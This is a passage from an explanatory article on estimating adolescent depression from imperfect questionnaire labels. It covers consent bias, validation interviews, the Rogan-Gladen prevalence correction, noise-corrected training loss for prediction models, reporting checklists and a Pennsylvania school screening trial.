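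Many parents don't reply. In the study by Radez and colleagues, only 214 of 1,165 pupils had a parent's form, even after up to five reminders. The pupils with a parent's form were more often girls and White British and had somewhat higher anxiety scores. Excluding the other pupils would have removed more than 80% of the dataset and changed its make-up.

Referrals by school staff may be racially biased, as Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents*. They compared giving every student a questionnaire with the usual practice of referring students whose behavior worried staff. Under the usual practice, Black students were more likely than others to be identified, but this difference disappeared when every student got the questionnaire. A model trained on teachers' reports could learn the same bias.

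### Depression as a hidden variable

Instead of choosing a rule, a team can use a statistical model that treats depression as a hidden state behind several measures and estimates how common it is and how often each measure is wrong. One yes-or-no test gives one number, the share of positive results, but there are three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Two tests give three numbers for five unknowns. Three tests give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the model can estimate them all, provided the tests' errors are unrelated among people in the same state.

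When only one test is available, the model depends on outside assumptions. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* applied this method to the PHQ-9 answers of 8,301 American adults, using accuracy figures from a meta-analysis. At a cut-off of 5, it estimated that 16% had major depression, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 88%. At a cut-off of 12, with strong assumptions about how common depression is, the range was still 1.3% to 8.2%. An earlier study applied the same approach to 27 European countries and could not establish any difference between them.

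Giving the same adolescent three questionnaires doesn't solve the problem, because someone who denies symptoms on one will probably deny them on the others. The hidden state would then be closer to "reports symptoms" than to depression. Reports from the adolescent, a parent and a teacher fit the assumption better, but an adolescent who denies symptoms and hides them from both adults would still look well.

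### Interviewing some of the adolescents

Clinical interviews with a random subsample measure the label's errors directly. Mkhize and colleagues interviewed 123 of their 500 pupils, chosen without regard to their scores. At a cut-off of 8, sensitivity was 86% and specificity 62%. These figures imply that 21 of the 123 were depressed and that 18 of those had a positive label. If one more of the 21 had scored below the cut-off, sensitivity would have been 81%.

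Because a random subsample contains so few depressed adolescents, many teams interview equal numbers with positive and negative labels. This gives a misleading sensitivity unless they weight the results. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease. Researchers check 50 flagged patients, of whom 49 have the disease, and 50 unflagged patients, of whom 3 do. Dividing 49 by 52 gives a sensitivity of 94%. But each flagged patient they checked represents 2 patients, and each unflagged one represents 20. An estimated 98 flagged and 60 unflagged patients therefore have the disease, so the sensitivity is 98 / 158, or 62%.

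Most of the interviews should go to adolescents with negative labels. In the school of 1,000, 105 pupils have a positive label and 895 a negative one. If a team interviewed 100 pupils with negative labels, it would expect to find four or five with depression, each representing about nine depressed pupils among the 895. By chance, it might find two or seven. The true sensitivity is 60%, but the team would estimate 77% if it found two and 49% if it found seven, even if it knew exactly how many pupils with positive labels were depressed.

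Researchers can do fewer interviews by making a student's chance of being interviewed depend on their screening score. *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* describes a school survey that followed up all students with high screening scores, 30% of those with middle scores and 10% of those with low scores. Because every student had some chance of selection, the researchers can weight the results to represent the whole school. If they had followed up only the high scorers, they could not have estimated how many depressed students the screen missed.

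The follow-up must also be able to find cases that the questionnaire missed. In Greece, students completed a scripted follow-up interview themselves on a computer, so a student who hid symptoms on the questionnaire could hide them again. *Accuracy of online survey assessment of mental disorders* describes a survey of Spanish university students that followed up with telephone interviews, but only among students who had given a number and agreed to a call. The most guarded students may well have declined. A clinician who can ask further questions and speak to a parent should find more hidden cases, but not all of them.

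### From error rates to a true rate

Once a team knows its label's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct its estimate of how common depression is. The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978, is

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Reversing the earlier formula for the share of people with a positive label gives an estimate of the share who have depression. For the school where 32% of pupils had a positive label, the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 71% found in Nepal give an estimate of 0.03 / 0.61, or about 5%. This estimate depends heavily on the specificity.

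| Assumed specificity | Estimated true prevalence |
|---|---|
| 65% | −5% |
| 68% | 0% |
| 71% | 5% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 85% | 23% |

Raising the specificity from 71% to 75% more than doubles the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 4.9% to 5.9%.

Applying the Nepal accuracy figures to the American national survey, in which 19.2% of 12- to 19-year-olds scored 10 or more, gives a corrected depression rate of −16%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that negative results arise when the assumed accuracy is wrong or comes from a population too different from the one in the study. They think the lack of suitable accuracy figures may be the main reason researchers rarely use the correction.

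Even plausible estimates can be very uncertain. The Nepal sensitivity figure came from 51 adolescents and the specificity figure from 362. Using Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the 5% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from 0% to 14%. The margin would shrink to 5 points if the team treated the Nepal figures as exact, but Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn against doing this in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. The margin is also only approximate, because the interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

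About 70% of the uncertainty in the 5% figure comes from the estimate of specificity. Interviewing more pupils who aren't depressed would reduce that uncertainty, but collecting more questionnaires would barely help.

### Training on imperfect labels

The same correction can be applied to a model's probabilities. If the label misses a share *r₁* of depressed adolescents and wrongly flags a share *r₀* of those without depression, a learned probability *q* corresponds to a true probability of (*q* − *r₀*) / (1 − *r₁* − *r₀*). In the school of 1,000, where *r₁* is 0.4 and *r₀* is 0.05, a prediction of 21.5% becomes 30%.

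A team can also build the correction into training. Let *L₁* be the loss for a prediction if the adolescent is depressed and *L₀* the loss if not. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with a *corrected loss*:

- for a positive label, [(1 − *r₀*) × *L₁* − *r₁* × *L₀*] / (1 − *r₁* − *r₀*)
- for a negative label, [(1 − *r₁*) × *L₀* − *r₀* × *L₁*] / (1 − *r₁* − *r₀*)

In the school, the corrected loss is 1.73 × *L₁* − 0.73 × *L₀* for a positive label and 1.09 × *L₀* − 0.09 × *L₁* for a negative one. A depressed adolescent has a 60% chance of a positive label and a 40% chance of a negative one, so the loss averages *L₁*, the same as if every label were right. Individual losses vary more than without the correction, so training needs more data. The correction mainly improves the predicted probabilities and the threshold, because errors of this kind don't change the ideal ranking.

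*Positive-unlabeled learning* suits health records, in which a diagnosis is fairly trustworthy but its absence means little. The model treats adolescents without a diagnosis as unknown rather than healthy. If a random 40% of depressed adolescents have a recorded diagnosis, the chance of a recorded diagnosis is 0.4 times the chance of depression, so a predicted 20% chance of a recorded diagnosis implies a 50% chance of depression. In practice the 40% are not random, because they are the adolescents whose parents or teachers noticed something and who could get an appointment.

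Using the full score also avoids losing information at the cut-off. If scores followed a bell curve and a fifth of adolescents were positive, a predictor that correlated at 0.50 with the score would correlate at only 0.35 with the yes-or-no label. A study using the label would need about twice as many participants to detect the link. Shani and Stade advise researchers to recruit people across the whole range of severity and to use a diagnosis only in a secondary analysis. Full scores don't correct for concealment, though. If depressed adolescents understate their symptoms by three points on average, a model trained on their scores will learn to predict scores three points too low.

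All of these corrections can fail when some adolescents hide their symptoms more than others. In the earlier example, the questionnaire missed 20% of depressed adolescents in group A and 50% in group B. A team that corrects both groups using the average miss rate, 35%, makes the false difference between them larger.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of depression | 10% | 10% |
| Share with a positive label | 12.5% | 9.5% |
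| Corrected with the average missed-case rate | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 10% | 10% |

Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when the errors differ. A team could estimate these rates by interviewing 500 randomly chosen adolescents from each group. About 50 in each group would be depressed, enough to estimate the share of depressed adolescents the questionnaire misses to within about 11 percentage points in one group and 14 in the other. A single error rate would also be wrong if the most depressed adolescents hide their symptoms the most, because it would correct severe cases too little and mild ones too much.

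Some methods try to estimate the error rates without interviews. If a few adolescents' voice recordings make it certain that they are depressed, the highest probability a model learns should equal 1 − *r₁*, which is 60% in the school. But if no recording is that conclusive and the highest probability is 45%, the method would estimate that the questionnaire misses 55% of depressed adolescents instead of the true 40%. A test set of questionnaire labels would not reveal the mistake.

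### Reporting what the label is

Recent guidelines cover how researchers should describe or judge the label. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting checklist for prediction models, authors should define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and report how and when they assessed it, including whether the assessment was the same across sociodemographic groups. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers the choice of reference standard and whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under study.

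PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a prediction model's results are likely to be biased. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether researchers determined the outcome without knowing the model's inputs. This is hard to achieve with self-reports, because the adolescent who fills in the PHQ-9 often also wrote the messages or answered the survey questions that the model uses as inputs.

The reporting checklists allow a paper to use a PHQ-9 score as its label, as long as it reports doing so. A useful description would give the version of the form, the cut-off, the period the questions cover, who could see the answers, how much time passed between the form and the recording, and how many adolescents skipped the form or left answers blank.

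### Acting on a positive or a negative result

The trial by Sekhar and colleagues shows how a positive label can lead to help even when many positive labels are wrong. It included 12,909 students in 14 Pennsylvania high schools. In each school, two of the four grades took the PHQ-9, while in the other two, staff referred students whose behavior worried them. A score above 10, or any sign of suicidal thoughts on the ninth item, counted as positive. A school team reviewed the case of each student with a high score and recommended services, and staff learned of possible suicidal thoughts the same day.

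| | Questionnaire for everyone | Staff referral only |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6,473 | 6,436 |
| Identified | 1,026 (15.9%) | 200 (3.1%) |
| Confirmed as needing follow-up | 233 (3.6%) | 64 (1.0%) |
| Started treatment or services | 80 (1.2%) | 35 (0.5%) |

Screening roughly doubled the odds of starting treatment, so about one more student started treatment for every 145 in the screened grades. The effect could be larger in normal conditions, since 30% of the students due for screening never got the form, many because of the pandemic.

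Only 23% of the students identified in the screened grades were confirmed, but that isn't the questionnaire's PPV because the school teams did not make diagnoses. In most unconfirmed cases, the records showed only a meeting or an outside referral, so some of those students may have been depressed. Among confirmed students who did not start treatment, the most common reasons were that the school could not get a parent's permission (45%) and that the student was already in treatment (34%).

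The trial measured whether students started treatment, not whether they got better. An editorial published with it, quoted by Physician's Weekly, questioned whether schools with fewer resources could do the same. One school left the trial after a single day of screening because of the demands on staff. An earlier trial in California middle schools found no effect on whether students started treatment, though it was smaller and its students were younger. *Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care* (Beck, Dryburgh and colleagues, 2024) found no eligible trials of the benefits or harms of screening young people, but its search ended before the Pennsylvania results appeared.

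A model's result is a reason to add a pupil to the interview list, but not to remove one. In the Pennsylvania schools, staff could refer any pupil whose behavior worried them, even if the pupil's PHQ-9 score was low. Pupils would lose that protection if a school canceled counseling appointments because a model rated them low risk. In the school of 1,000, a negative label lowers a pupil's chance of depression from 10% to 4.5%, but 40 of the 100 depressed pupils have negative labels.
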